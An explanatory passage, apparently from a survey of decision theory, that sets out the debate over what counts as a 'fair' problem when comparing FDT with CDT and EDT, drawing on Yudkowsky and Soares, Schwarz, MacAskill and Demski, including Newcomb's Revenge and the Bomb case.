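The argument from payoffs also needs a standard of success. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no theory can do best in every problem, since a mind reader could pay people for following EDT. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They have no formal definition of fairness and say that one would let them test the claim more systematically.

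Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript describes a similar class of "decision-determined" problems. In these, the outcome, or the probability of each outcome, depends only on the type of decision an agent makes, and the rule is the same for everyone. Yudkowsky designed Gloria to always pick the decision with the best expected outcome, so nobody can systematically beat her at such problems, but he doesn't claim that her success proves her rational. Many real problems fall outside the class. For instance, Parfit's driver might judge a hitchhiker by whether he blushes, and some people blush more easily than others whatever they are going to do.

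A game that Yudkowsky and Soares describe in a footnote shows why fairness is hard to define. Suppose a machine contains a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent. Each player presses a red or a green button and wins $1,000 unless the copy presses the same one. A CDT agent might press the other button and win, but Fiona always presses the same button as her copy and gets nothing. Once the copy's choice is fixed, the payoff depends only on which button a player presses, yet the game seems unfair to Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare her result with a CDT agent's result against a copy of that CDT agent. They don't know a general way to find the corresponding game for another agent.

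Schwarz objects that the informal definition already favours FDT, because the theories disagree about what "depends" means. A causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. An evidential theorist can count any correlation as dependence, and EDT will then often do best. In his post on binding, Schwarz adds that Newcomb's Revenge, which enriches people who would two-box in the original problem, is no less fair than the original. Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem.

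A reader of that post defended FDT on the grounds that people constantly judge one another's character to decide whom to trust, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so their everyday dealings may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. The dispute then depends on which problems people face and what they value. These are empirical questions, and neither side offered data on them.

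Demski proposes a more exact setting in his comments on MacAskill's critique. He represents a decision problem as a one-player game tree that branches at every chance event and every choice. The player picks a complete strategy at the start, and the best strategy is the one with the highest expected utility over the whole tree. He says nobody can write down an unfair problem in this form. The definition doesn't yet cover games with several players or uncertainty about logical facts.

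In such a tree, UDT recommends the best overall strategy. CDT also requires the strategy to be best from each later point onwards, which is called subgame optimality. Planning to take Left in Bomb is the best overall strategy, but it is not best from the one point where the agent can see the bomb. Demski thinks she can ignore subgame optimality because she will almost certainly never reach that point, while MacAskill thinks that if she does reach it, only subgame optimality matters.
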